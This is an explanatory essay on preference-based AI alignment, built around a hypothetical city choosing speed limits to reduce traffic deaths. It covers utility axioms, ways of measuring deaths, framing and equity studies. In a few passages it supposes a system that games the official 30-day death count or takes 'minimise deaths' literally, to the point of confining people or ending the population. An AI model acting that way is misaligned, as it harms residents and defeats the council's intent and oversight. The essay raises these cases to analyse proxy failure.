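# Can an AI model and satisfy human preferences about outcomes such as avoiding deaths?

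## The question, the argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act according to what people want or value. Much of the field treats this as a matter of preferences. A system learns which states of the world people rank above others, then tries to bring about the higher-ranked ones. This seems less straightforward for deaths than for a choice of film, because people say they want fewer deaths but also drive fast and vote for roads on which some people will certainly die.

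In a hypothetical city of one million people, traffic kills 60 residents a year. Lower speed limits would reduce that to 45, but would add ten million hours a year to residents' travel time, about ten hours each. The city council leaves the decision to an AI system and tells it to "do what the residents prefer". What should the system do?

If everyone runs the same risk, the lower limits cut a resident's chance of dying on the roads in a given year from 60 in a million to 45 in a million, and take ten hours of that resident's time. Across the city, that is about 667,000 hours, or roughly 76 years, per death avoided. This is about a lifetime of hours for each life saved, but the comparison settles little because the hours are spread across a million people. The 15 deaths avoided are statistical deaths, which are expected deaths spread over many people's small risks, with no known victim.

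### Preferences, utilities and objectives

An *outcome* is a state of the world, described in the respects that matter to the choice. In the city, these are deaths and hours, at least to begin with. A *preference* ranks one outcome, or one gamble over outcomes, above another. Gambles matter here because a speed limit gives a resident only chances of various outcomes. A *utility function* assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, and the *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. An *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train an AI system to increase. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the objective is the expected sum of the rewards.

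Preference-based alignment aims to give the system an objective that matches the residents' utility functions, which requires the residents to have utility functions. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of when a person has one, which puts four conditions, or axioms, on the person's preferences over gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the axioms and the main doubts about each.

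Completeness means that, for any two options, a person either ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. A resident's preferences are incomplete if the resident cannot say which of "45 deaths and ten lost hours" and "60 deaths and no lost hours" is better, but will not call them equal either. Whether that is a fault depends on what a preference is. If a preference is whatever a person chooses, preferences are always complete, because the resident has to choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and many of them think that people need not have a judgement about every pair. They usually require only that a person be able to fill in the gaps without breaking the other conditions.

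Transitivity rules out circular preferences. A resident who likes a speed limit of 30 km/h at least as much as 40, and 40 at least as much as 50, must like 30 at least as much as 50. People can violate transitivity when they focus on a different feature in each comparison. Suppose someone trades car A for car B because B is faster, then B for C because C is safer, and then pays $50 to get A back because A is prettier than C. They now have the car they started with and $50 less, and nothing stops them from repeating the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay from the AI literature that argues for coherence, opens its discussion with a similar circle of preferences among pizza toppings.

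Continuity is the condition that bears most directly on deaths. Suppose there are three possible outcomes for a resident, ranked from worst to best: dying on the roads this year, surviving but losing ten hours, and surviving and keeping the ten hours. Under continuity, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. So there must be some chance of death, *p*, at which the resident is indifferent between running that risk to keep the ten hours and giving up the hours to avoid it. Many people would deny that any chance of losing their life is worth a gain of $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. This is a good answer about behaviour, but a weaker one against someone who thinks that, on reflection, they should have left the bill where it was.

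Under independence, the parts that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a court will strike down whatever the council decides and leave the present speed limits in place. A resident who preferred a limit of 30 to a limit of 40 before hearing about the court should still prefer it afterwards, because if the court intervenes, the limits will be the same whichever option the council chose.

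### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility meets the four conditions.

For one resident, the construction assigns a utility of 0 to the worst outcome (death) and 1 to the best (surviving with the ten hours). The middle outcome is exactly as good as a gamble with chance *p* of death and chance 1 − *p* of the best outcome, so its utility must be 1 − *p*. Independence allows us to replace the middle outcome with this gamble inside any larger gamble, which is why we can compare gambles by their average utility.

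Under the present limits the resident's expected utility is 1 − 0.000060, or 0.999940. Under the lower limits it is (1 − 0.000045) × (1 − *p*). If *p* is 5 in a million, that comes to about 0.999950 and the resident should want the lower limits. If *p* is 30 in a million, it comes to about 0.999925 and the resident should want to keep things as they are. The break-even point is almost exactly 15 in a million. This calculation assumes that residents think only of their own risk, which is false of most people, but it shows what the council would need to know. The number *p* is a *trade-off rate*: it fixes how much of one good a person gives up for a unit of another. (Economists usually express the rate in money, as the value of a statistical life.)

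The theorem does not show that any actual resident meets the four conditions. The zero and the unit on each person's scale are arbitrary, so the theorem gives no absolute level of utility and no way to compare one resident's utility with another's. Two residents can have the same *p* even if one finds losing ten hours miserable and the other barely minds it, as long as their feelings about dying differ in the same proportion. The theorem also covers only gambles whose probabilities are given. Later theorems by Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey extend the approach to people who have to supply their own probabilities, but they require further assumptions.

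Philosophers still disagree about whether a reasonable person has to meet the four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Someone who calls a human life priceless is in effect raising one of the first two.

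### The argument in six premises

The case for thinking that an AI system could do what the council asks runs as follows.

1. Someone can define the outcome. "Fewer traffic deaths" has to pick out states of the world that a system can tell apart.
2. Each resident's preferences about that outcome are coherent, and they contain a usable trade-off rate between deaths and other things, such as time.
3. There is an acceptable way to combine the preferences of a million residents into one ranking.
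4. A system can learn those preferences from what the residents say or do.
5. An objective can state the preferences, and it stays faithful to them when a capable system optimises it.
6. Satisfying the preferences gives the residents what they value.

If all six premises hold, an AI system can satisfy people's preferences about avoiding deaths, and people will be glad that it did. "Coherent" in premise 2 means that the resident's preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, or at least that the resident could fill in any missing preferences without violating the other conditions.

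Premise 2 requires a usable rate, not an exact one. A resident who cannot say whether their *p* is 30 or 300 in a million still has a clear preference about this policy, because they would prefer the present limits at any value in that range, but a resident who wavers between 5 and 30 in a million has no clear preference. The same vague preferences might therefore be enough to settle one decision but not another, and something similar is probably true of the other premises.

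Premise 2 also does not imply the later premises. Even if a million residents all had perfectly coherent preferences, premise 3 would remain open because their utility scales have no common unit. Premise 6 would remain open too, because a person can coherently want something that is bad for them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes four assumptions that it finds throughout the field and calls "preferentist". They are that people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function; that expected utility is the right standard for rational agents, including AI systems; that aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences; and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. The six premises cover much of the same ground, but they also address what the outcome is and whether an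 objective survives optimisation, and they do not assume that the AI system itself has to be an expected-utility maximiser. The paper rejects all four assumptions and proposes aligning systems with agreed standards for the roles they play.

### Predicting preferences, having them and satisfying them

The question "can an AI and human preferences about deaths fit together?" runs together three achievements that can come apart.

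A system might predict what people prefer. For example, it might correctly forecast from a resident's age, commute and voting record that she will oppose lower speed limits, as a good pollster could. We can't infer from such a forecast what the system would do if someone gave it control of the speed limits.

A system might also have coherent preferences of its own, meaning only that its choices between outcomes satisfy the four conditions. This does not imply that it has feelings or experiences. A system that ranked policies only by the number of deaths would be coherent, but it would slow the whole city to walking pace to save one more person, which hardly any resident wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that knowing a system is coherent gives very little information about it, because one can describe even an "agent" that does nothing as maximising some utility function.

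Finally, a system might act to satisfy people's preferences, which is what the council asked for. Such a system needs some ability to predict preferences, but it is much less clear that it needs coherent preferences across every situation it could meet. A navigation program can rank routes consistently while planning a trip without ranking anything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that limited systems like this may be safer and more faithful to human values, which are themselves incomplete. Evidence that a model forecasts a referendum well therefore supports premise 4, but showing that its own rankings are transitive does not directly support any of the six premises.

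### Where the question comes from

Driving has long been an example in this literature, and the best-known version for self-driving cars is the trolley problem, in which a car that cannot stop has to hit one person or another. Roff (2018) argued in *The folly of trolleys* that the fixation on this case hides many other design choices that matter more morally. The city's decision is closer to the choices she had in mind, because the limit affects how many victims there will be without anyone selecting them. A related criticism, in an AIhub article on autonomous traffic agents such as self-driving cars and delivery robots, is that developers typically optimise these systems for safety and efficiency without designing them to handle conflicts between values explicitly. Any system that pursues both safety and efficiency trades one off against the other at some rate, even if nobody deliberately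 chose that rate.

*How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (Creighton, 2019) reports a toll-road example from Kaj Sotala, who researches how AI systems might learn human values. One driver will pay five dollars to save five minutes but will not pay ten. Another always takes the shortest route, whatever it costs. A system that plans routes for both needs to estimate the most each would pay to save a minute. The first driver's limit is between one and two dollars, and the second, taken literally, has no limit. Sotala then considers someone who always takes the slow road to save money but has a heart attack and needs to reach a hospital. A system that has only recorded past choices can represent this person's preference for saving money but not the reason for it, so it cannot tell when the preference no longer applies.

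*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) had already made this point as a criticism of the von Neumann–Morgenstern notion of preference, which treats a preference as a black box. That works for economists, who can model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it, but much less well for a machine that has to apply old preferences to new situations. Sotala's example is American property law, which once gave a landowner control of everything above the land, without limit. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. As Sotala reads it, the change took little from landowners and made air travel possible, and nobody could have worked that out just from knowing that landowners preferred unlimited ownership.

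Preferences are also only one of the things an AI system might follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, divides alignment into a technical part (how to encode values in a system) and a normative part (which values to encode), and argues that technical work alone cannot settle which values to choose. He distinguishes several possible targets. Suppose the council had said "cut traffic deaths" instead. The targets would then come apart like this:

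| Target | What the system would go by in the city |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal words. Closing every road would comply. |
| Intentions | What the council meant: fewer deaths in a city where people can still get to work. |
| Revealed preferences | How residents drive and vote now, speeding included. |
| Informed preferences | What residents would want if they knew the figures and reasoned well about them. |
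| Interests | What makes residents' lives go better, whether or not they would choose it. |
| Values | What the city ought to do by its own moral standards, which might protect a child on foot against a majority of drivers. |

The council's actual instruction, to do what the residents prefer, could mean either of the two middle rows. Residents who speed because they have never thought about the risk might want the lower limits once they saw the figures, but a system that went by their current driving would keep the limits where they are.

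## What counts as the outcome when the aim is to avoid deaths

Everyone in the city will die eventually, so the lower limits postpone 15 deaths a year rather than prevent them for good. Fifteen people who would have died on the roads this year will die later, mostly of something else. Premise 1 requires someone to define the outcome that the council wants less of, and "fewer deaths" has several definitions that can rank the same policies differently.

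### Five measures of mortality

*Deaths in a period* is a count, such as 60 a year. *Risk per person* is that count divided by the population, and *deaths per kilometre* is the count divided by the distance people travel. *Life-years* measure how much longer people live because of a policy. *Quality-adjusted life-years*, or QALYs, multiply each of those years by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as being dead.

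Ratios and counts can move in opposite directions. According to the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, motor vehicles killed 4,200 people in the United States in 1913 and 42,789 in 2024, roughly a tenfold rise. The population grew about three and a half times, so the risk per person nearly tripled. But deaths per 10,000 registered vehicles fell by 96%, from 33 to 1.44. Whether cars became more or less deadly therefore depends on whether one counts deaths per person or per vehicle.

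The same thing could happen in the city. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency, gives a national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about 7.4 per billion kilometres. If the city's residents drive 8 billion kilometres a year, their 60 deaths come to a similar rate of 7.5 per billion. Suppose the council builds a ring road that attracts 2 billion kilometres of extra driving, at 5 deaths per billion. Deaths rise from 60 to 70, but the rate falls from 7.5 to 7. A system that aimed to reduce deaths per kilometre would build the road, and could lower the rate further by paying people to drive around it at night when they had no need to travel. The per-kilometre rate has some merit, since people usually travel to get somewhere, but using it as the objective assumes that every kilometre is worth driving.

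Counting life-years raises the separate question of whether it matters who survives. Suppose a city can afford only one of two safety policies. Policy A saves ten people aged 80, and policy B saves seven people aged 20. Each 80-year-old saved would live exactly nine more years, and each 20-year-old sixty. The average health weight for those years is 0.7 for the older group and 0.9 for the younger group.

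| Measure | Policy A (ten aged 80) | Policy B (seven aged 20) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided, counted over 1 year | 10 | 7 | A |
| Deaths avoided, counted over 20 years | 0 | 7 | B |
| Deaths avoided, counted over 100 years | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Life-years gained | 90 | 420 | B |
| QALYs gained | 63 | 378 | B |

Measured in life-years, policy A would have to save 47 people to beat policy B. The first three rows show that the plain count is no more neutral than life-years. It favours A only if the council stops counting early enough, because after nine years everyone A saved has died. Risk per person gives the same ranking as the count, because the city has a million residents under either policy.

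People who prefer to measure life-years think that someone who dies at 20 loses much more than someone who dies at 80, while people who prefer to count deaths think that each resident has an equal claim to rescue, however many years they have left. Both positions seem reasonable, and the choice between them can affect how much improvement is measured. NHTSA recorded a 4.3% fall in US traffic deaths between 2023 and 2024, but deaths rose by 7.1% among people over 75 and fell by 9.1% among those aged 25 to 34. The number of life-years lost therefore probably fell by a larger percentage than the number of deaths.

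QALYs are also disputed. If a third policy saves eight 20-year-olds with a chronic condition that lowers their health weight to 0.7, it gains 480 life-years but only 336 QALYs. It saves more lives and life-years than policy B but gains fewer QALYs. Critics object that weighting life-years by health makes saving a disabled person count for less than saving someone else, even if the disabled person values their life just as much.

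The choice of measure can also change how the city's original decision looks. If the 15 people whom the lower limits save each year would live another 40 years on average, the limits gain 600 life-years. The ten million hours of extra travel come to about 1,140 years, so a system that treated an hour in a car as an hour lost from life would reject the lower limits. That assumption is unreasonable, since people in cars talk, think and listen to music. Counting deaths or life-years doesn't measure how much worse the extra travel makes an hour, but if it makes it only a fifth worse, the loss is about 230 years, well below the 600 gained.

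### Where official counts draw the line

Even after choosing the plain count, the council needs a rule for which deaths are traffic deaths. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), the annual US census of traffic deaths, includes a crash only if it involves a motor vehicle on a road customarily open to the public and someone dies within 30 days. The Alaska Department of Transportation's *Summary of FARS Definitions and Criteria* adds that the death must result directly from the crash and that nobody may have caused it deliberately. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, gives a very similar international definition, which also excludes suicides.

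The 30-day limit is a convention, but it excludes few deaths. *ANSI D16.1-2007, 7th Edition Definitions*, the US standard for classifying crashes, assumes that about 98% of deaths within a year of a crash occur in the first 30 days. France once used a seven-day limit, and SWOV reports that Spain and Portugal used to count only people who died at the scene.

Deaths away from public roads are a bigger omission, and their number is less certain. National Safety Council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates* puts them at 900 to 1,900 a year, and separately estimates 800 to 1,000 deaths that occur more than 30 days after the crash. However, Streetsblog USA's *Why Does the Vision Zero Movement Stop at the Edge of the Road* (2024) cites a federal figure of 3,990 off-road deaths for 2021, which would raise that year's toll by nearly a tenth. NHTSA's *Non-Traffic Surveillance* (2024) explains that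 its national figures for these crashes are weighted estimates because no complete record exists. The 2024 totals also fit the range of 900 to 1,900 poorly. The National Safety Council, which counts deaths within a year of the crash and in all places, reports 3,535 more than the census, but its two ranges for what the census omits add up to 2,900 at most.

Some of the boundary cases are odd:

- If a fleeing driver dies by crashing into a police roadblock, the death does not count. If another motorist hits the same roadblock and dies, it does.
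- A fatal heart attack counts if the crash caused it, but not if it came first.
- The lanes around a public car park count as road, but the aisles between the parking spaces do not.
- A crash during a hurricane is outside the census if the hurricane caused it. A crash on the debris after the storm has ended is inside.
- Since 2022, crashes that involve only motorised bicycles have been outside the census, although such crashes can still kill people.

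None of this seriously affects premise 1 as long as the council only wants to compare two speed limits. The 30-day rule would miss about one of the city's deaths each year under either policy. An imprecise boundary changes the ranking only if a policy moves deaths into or out of the official count, for instance if lower limits led drivers to cut through private roads and car parks. A capable system rewarded for a low official count would have a reason to look for such policies, such as paying for intensive care that keeps crash victims alive until day 31. Proxies generally have this weakness under optimisation, so a boundary that is precise enough for statistics may not be precise enough for an objective.

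### Taking "minimise deaths" literally

Suppose the council drops the accounting rules and tells the system to minimise traffic deaths. The system could do this by closing every road, but that would also stop ambulances and food deliveries, so more people would die of other causes. The obvious fix is to tell the system to minimise deaths from all causes.

A system with this objective would reopen some roads. It would also have grounds to ban swimming, ladders and alcohol, to set everyone's diet, and to keep people indoors whenever that was safer. The objective gives no weight to freedom or enjoyment, so even a tiny reduction in risk justifies any restriction.

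Confinement still only postpones deaths. Each person dies exactly once, so over a long enough period the number of deaths equals the number of people alive at the start plus the number of births. Speed limits cannot change this total unless they change the number of births. Each prevented birth lowers it by one. Killing the present residents would also lower it, because they would have died anyway and the descendants they would otherwise have had would never be born. The way to minimise deaths over all time is therefore to end the population as soon as possible.

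A shorter period avoids that result but rewards the system for moving deaths past the deadline. If the system counts deaths by calendar year, it gains as much from delaying a death from December to January as from giving someone another fifty years. Maximising total life-years fixes this, but it makes births extremely valuable. A child who lives to 80 adds 80 life-years, whereas each person saved in the example above added nine or sixty. The system would promote as many births as possible, whether or not anyone wanted more children.

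The council would reject all of these plans and could probably explain why easily, but it would appeal to things it never mentioned in the instruction, such as freedom and the wishes of would-be parents. It might try to rule out the last few plans by telling the system to consider only people who already exist, or who will exist whatever the system does.

### Choices that change who exists

Road policy complicates that restriction because it affects who will exist. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had met or conceived at a slightly different time, someone else would have been born. Lower speed limits change when a million people get home. After a few generations, most of the city's inhabitants might be different people from those who would have lived there under the present limits.

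A woman born in 2090 in the city that kept its high limits might die on the road at 30. If the lower limits would have led to different people being born, she would never have existed under them. Provided her life was worth living, the high limits were not worse for her than the lower ones. Yet something seems to have gone wrong if the city has more early deaths than it needed to. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

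For cases in which the same number of people would live either way, Parfit proposed comparing how well off the people in each outcome are, whether or not they are the same people. By this standard, the council can say that fewer early deaths in 2090 would be better. The standard does not cover populations of different sizes, and Parfit looked for a satisfactory theory of those cases without finding one. This gap matters little for next year's death toll, since nearly all of next year's victims are alive today, but it becomes serious if the system has to add up deaths or life-years over a century.

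### Which differences make a different outcome

People may also disagree about whether two deaths are the same kind of outcome. Suppose the city could replace all human drivers with automated vehicles, cutting yearly deaths from 60 to 45 with no loss of time. A resident who supports the lower speed limits because they save 15 lives opposes the automated vehicles. If outcomes consist only of deaths and hours, her preferences seem incoherent, because she accepts losing the ten hours to cut deaths from 60 to 45 but rejects the same reduction when it takes none of her time.

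She could reply that being killed by a machine is a different outcome from being killed by a human driver, in which case she has not contradicted herself. But the same reply can make almost anyone's preferences consistent. Suppose a resident has circular preferences about speed limits, preferring 30 km/h to 40, 40 to 50, and 50 to 30. He could say that "30 when the alternative was 40" is a different outcome from "30 when the alternative was 50", and likewise for the other limits. His three choices then involve six outcomes, none of which appears in more than one choice. Transitivity restricts his preferences only when outcomes recur across choices, so he no longer violates it.

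In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome argued from cases like this that if people may distinguish outcomes however they like, conditions such as transitivity rule out hardly any pattern of choice. The conditions constrain choice only if some differences between outcomes would be irrational grounds for preferring one to another. Broome therefore proposed to treat two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. He called the resulting constraints rational requirements of indifference.

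Something other than a person's pattern of choices has to limit how outcomes are described. If we avoided talk of rational preferences by counting two outcomes as different whenever the person prefers one to the other, no violation could ever be established. Each apparent violation would be evidence of a preference, and therefore of a difference between the outcomes that explains the violation away.

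Broome's limits on which differences can justify a preference seem to be value judgements themselves, because they depend on a view about what is worth caring about. This is not much of an objection to Broome, who was arguing against the view that rationality requires only consistency and never bears on what a person should want. It is more of a problem for anyone who hoped that an AI system could start from coherent preferences and avoid making value judgements.

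The coherence conditions can still rule out some preferences if the distinctions between outcomes stay fixed. Suppose the council accepts that machine-caused deaths are a separate category, and a resident prefers 60 deaths from human drivers to 45 from machines. If she also prefers 50 deaths from machines to 60 from human drivers, and presumably 45 from machines to 50, her preferences are still circular. So the system can test for coherence if someone fixes the list of relevant differences in advance and does not add to it each time a resident's preferences turn out to be circular.

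Someone still has to list which differences between outcomes count. The list should leave out differences of wording, since "45 die" and "15 fewer die than before" can describe the same state of the world, though people may respond to them differently. It should also leave out the colour of the car that hits someone. Whether a machine or a person was driving is a harder case. The victim is equally dead, which is a good reason to ignore the difference, but residents may reasonably care about whether anyone is answerable for a death, or whether one software fault could kill many people at once. If the list leaves this difference out, the system will treat a resident's opposition to machine drivers as a mistake and may replace the human drivers anyway. If the list includes it, up to 15 more people may die each year because of a preference that others regard as a prejudice.

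Some residents may also care about the victim's race or income. A system could represent those differences as easily as any others and could find coherent preferences over them, but the council would have strong moral reasons to leave them out when it decides how much weight to give a death on the roads. Premise 1 is therefore true in the sense that someone can define the outcome well enough for a system to act on it, but the council can't determine which definition to use from the instruction "do what the residents prefer".

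## Whether one person's preferences about deaths are coherent

Suppose the council defines an outcome as the number of traffic deaths in a year and the hours of extra travel. A system can then check whether a resident ranks these outcomes coherently. Psychologists and economists have given people many choices of this kind, and the answers often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Some violations look like mistakes. Others occur because people want something reasonable that the number of deaths doesn't measure, such as a fair spread of risk.

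### The same deaths in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave students a choice between two programmes against a disease "expected to kill 600 people". One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C and D are the same programmes as A and B, described in different words.

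A coherent person could choose either programme. Both have an expected 400 deaths, so the choice depends on whether each further death matters more or less to that person than the one before. But a coherent person would choose the same programme under both wordings. Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment did not show any individual student contradicting themselves. If the two groups were alike, though, 72% of students would choose the sure programme when they read about people saved and 78% would gamble when they read about people dying, so at least half would change their choice with the wording.

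Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss affects them less. The wording changes the reference point. When outcomes are described as lives saved, saving 200 people seems more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure programme. When they are described as deaths, losing 400 seems more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

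The result has replicated well, at about half its original size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the disease problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples and found a statistically significant effect in 86% of them. The standardised difference between the two wordings was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, also estimates the effect at about 0.60, partly because a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries produced a very similar figure. An effect of that size is comparable to raising the share of people who choose an option from 36% to 64%.

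The psychologist David Mandel objected that the two wordings may describe different outcomes. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On those readings A is better than C, so someone who accepts A but rejects C is being consistent. When Mandel asked people how they understood the numbers in a similar problem, 64% said "at least" and 30% said "exactly".

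He also tried adding the word "exactly" to the options. Without it, 58% chose the sure option when it saved people and 26% when it let people die. With it, 59% and 43% did. The gap halved, but Mandel had only about 38 people in each group and the reduction was not statistically significant. *Exactly*, by Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and still found a strong effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who always includes "exactly" when he runs the problem in class, got 63% and 25% from 250 students.

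Each wording also leaves something out. For example, "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400. Most earlier experiments found that the effect disappeared when the options gave both numbers, but those experiments were small. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested 1,697 US adults on four problems, one of them about a disease that threatened 3,000 people. With the usual incomplete wording, participants chose the gamble 23.8% of the time when the options described gains and 47.5% of the time when they described losses. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%.

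So incomplete descriptions seem to account for more than half of the effect, but not all of it. DeKay warns that a difference between groups need not hold for individuals, and his percentages pool the disease problem with problems about crops, animals and money. Still, a gap of ten percentage points means that at least one choice in ten would change under the other wording. The true share could be much higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out.

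The council could easily run into this. An untested traffic-control scheme could have a one-in-three chance of preventing 45 of the city's 60 deaths and a two-in-three chance of preventing none, while the lower limits would prevent 15 for certain. Both options would prevent 15 deaths on average. Residents will probably support the limits more if the system asks whether to "save 15 people for certain" than if it asks whether to "let 45 people die for certain".

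### Certainty and the size of a risk

People's answers also change when the description of the deaths stays the same and only their probability changes. Tversky and Kahneman asked about an epidemic and found that most respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. But when both probabilities were a tenth as large, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100.

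No utility function allows both answers. Let L(*n*) be how bad it is to lose *n* lives, with L(0) = 0. If someone thinks the sure loss is worse, then L(75) > 0.8 × L(100). If they also prefer the 10% chance, then 0.1 × L(75) < 0.08 × L(100), so L(75) < 0.8 × L(100), which contradicts the first inequality. The two answers violate independence, because the 10% and 8% gambles are the original options, each with a 10% chance of applying and nobody dying otherwise.

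In another version of the question, respondents read that lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, which had a probability of 10%. If it did, they could choose between a sure loss of 75 lives and an 80% chance of losing 100. Overall, these options are the same as the earlier 10% and 8% gambles, yet people chose as they had when the loss was sure. They seem to have reacted to the word "sure" and ignored the 90% chance that it would never apply. This result fits badly with the defence that certain deaths are special because they leave no room for hope, since no death was certain here.

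People's answers also respond too little to the size of a risk reduction. In theory, a person should be willing to pay nearly twice as much when a small reduction is doubled. In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys that asked people what they would pay to reduce various health risks, and found that the stated amounts usually rose by much less than that, and sometimes hardly at all.

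To see why payment should be nearly proportional, take a resident under the present limits, with a risk of 60 in a million, and keep the earlier scale from 0 (death) to 1 (surviving with no lost hours). Let u(*t*) be the utility of surviving with *t* lost hours. The most hours she should give up for a risk reduction *r* is the *t* at which

(1 − 0.000060 + *r*) × u(*t*) = 1 − 0.000060.

For small risks, this makes u(*t*) almost exactly 1 − *r*. Suppose she would give up at most five hours to cut her risk by 5 in a million, and at most six hours to cut it by 15 in a million. Losing five hours then lowers her utility by 5 millionths of a unit, and losing six lowers it by 15 millionths. These answers are coherent only if the sixth hour is ten times as bad as an average hour among the first five. It is much more likely that she thinks of both 5 in a million and 15 in a million as "a tiny risk".

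The system's conclusion about the speed limits therefore depends on which of her answers it uses. The lower limits would reduce her risk of death by 15 in a million and take ten hours of her time. If the system extrapolates from her answer about the smaller reduction, at a rate of one hour per millionth, it will conclude that she would give up fifteen hours and so wants the lower limits. But if it asks her about the larger reduction directly, she will give up only six hours, which implies that she wants to keep the current limits.

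Hammitt and Graham, working with Phaedra Corso, later found that answers came much closer to proportional when the questions showed the risks as dots on a page. Part of the insensitivity therefore seems to come from difficulty understanding small numbers, which leaves open what people would prefer if they understood them.

### Equal risks and large accidents

Some conflicts remain even when everyone understands the numbers. Suppose there are three policies affecting two residents, Ann and Ben. Under the first, Ann is certain to die and Ben is safe. Under the second, each faces an independent 50% risk of dying. Under the third, a coin toss decides which one dies.

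| Policy | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Independent risks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The expected number of deaths is one in every row. Many people would think independent risks fairer than singling out Ann. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney worked out what this preference implies for someone whose utility depends only on the number of deaths. Let u(*n*) now be the utility of *n* deaths. Preferring independent risks means that

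0.25 × u(0) + 0.5 × u(1) + 0.25 × u(2) > u(1),

which we can rearrange as u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2). In words, going from no deaths to one is worse than going from one death to two. The same argument works if other people are going to die whatever happens, so each further death has to matter less than the one before. Keeney calls such a utility function risk prone, because it favours a gamble between few deaths and many over a certain number in between. In the disease problem it would favour the gamble under either wording.

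Many people also want to avoid large accidents. They would accept one certain death to avoid a 50% chance of two, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. That requires u(1) > 0.5 × u(0) + 0.5 × u(2), or u(0) − u(1) < u(1) − u(2), which is the opposite of the condition for equal risks. No utility function over the number of deaths can satisfy both conditions. The simplest objective, minimising expected deaths, avoids the contradiction but satisfies neither preference, because it scores all three policies in the table equally.

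A 1982 technical note on Keeney's theorem, subtitled *Some Empirical Results*, reports that a majority of participants preferred the certain loss of one unidentified person in a population of *N* to independent risks of 1 in *N* for everybody. In a city of a million, the independent risks would give about a 37% chance of no deaths, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. Later research on whether people are averse to catastrophes is mixed, with more evidence against such aversion than for it.

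The result also doesn't show that the majority were indifferent to fairness. If the unidentified victim is equally likely to be anyone, each person's risk is 1 in *N* under both options, so there is no unfairness to remove. Keeney's theorem implies a preference for independent risks here only because it assumes that nothing matters except the number of deaths. A person can consistently want to equalize unequal risks and, when risks are already equal, prefer a smaller accident, as long as their utility function depends on more than the number of deaths.

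### Deciding by coin toss

The coin toss gives Ann and Ben equal risks and never kills both, so it seems to satisfy both wishes. But it poses a problem for expected utility theory. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin between two people with equal claims can be better than choosing one of them, because the toss gives the other person a fair chance.

Suppose a resident regards "Ann dies" and "Ben dies" as equally bad. By independence, she can replace "Ben dies" with "Ann dies" in the coin toss without making the toss better or worse. Ann then dies whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is the same as choosing Ann's death outright. So the resident has to regard the original toss as no better than choosing Ann's death, and if she thinks it is better because it is fairer, she violates independence. Diamond raised this objection to using expected utility for social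 decisions, but he was willing to accept independence for a person's private choices. A resident judging speed limits falls between these two cases, because the preferences are hers but concern what happens to other people.

The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Ann dies after losing a fair toss" differs from "Ann dies because the council chose her", and that difference is surely a rational reason to prefer one to the other. John Broome, who wanted to limit which differences can make outcomes distinct, accepts this one. If the resident is comparing three outcomes instead of two, independence no longer forces her to rank the toss equally with choosing Ann. The fuller description also explains why she should not demand another toss after Ann loses, because Ann has already had her fair chance. Someone who merely preferred a toss to a certain victim would seem to have a reason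 to keep tossing forever.

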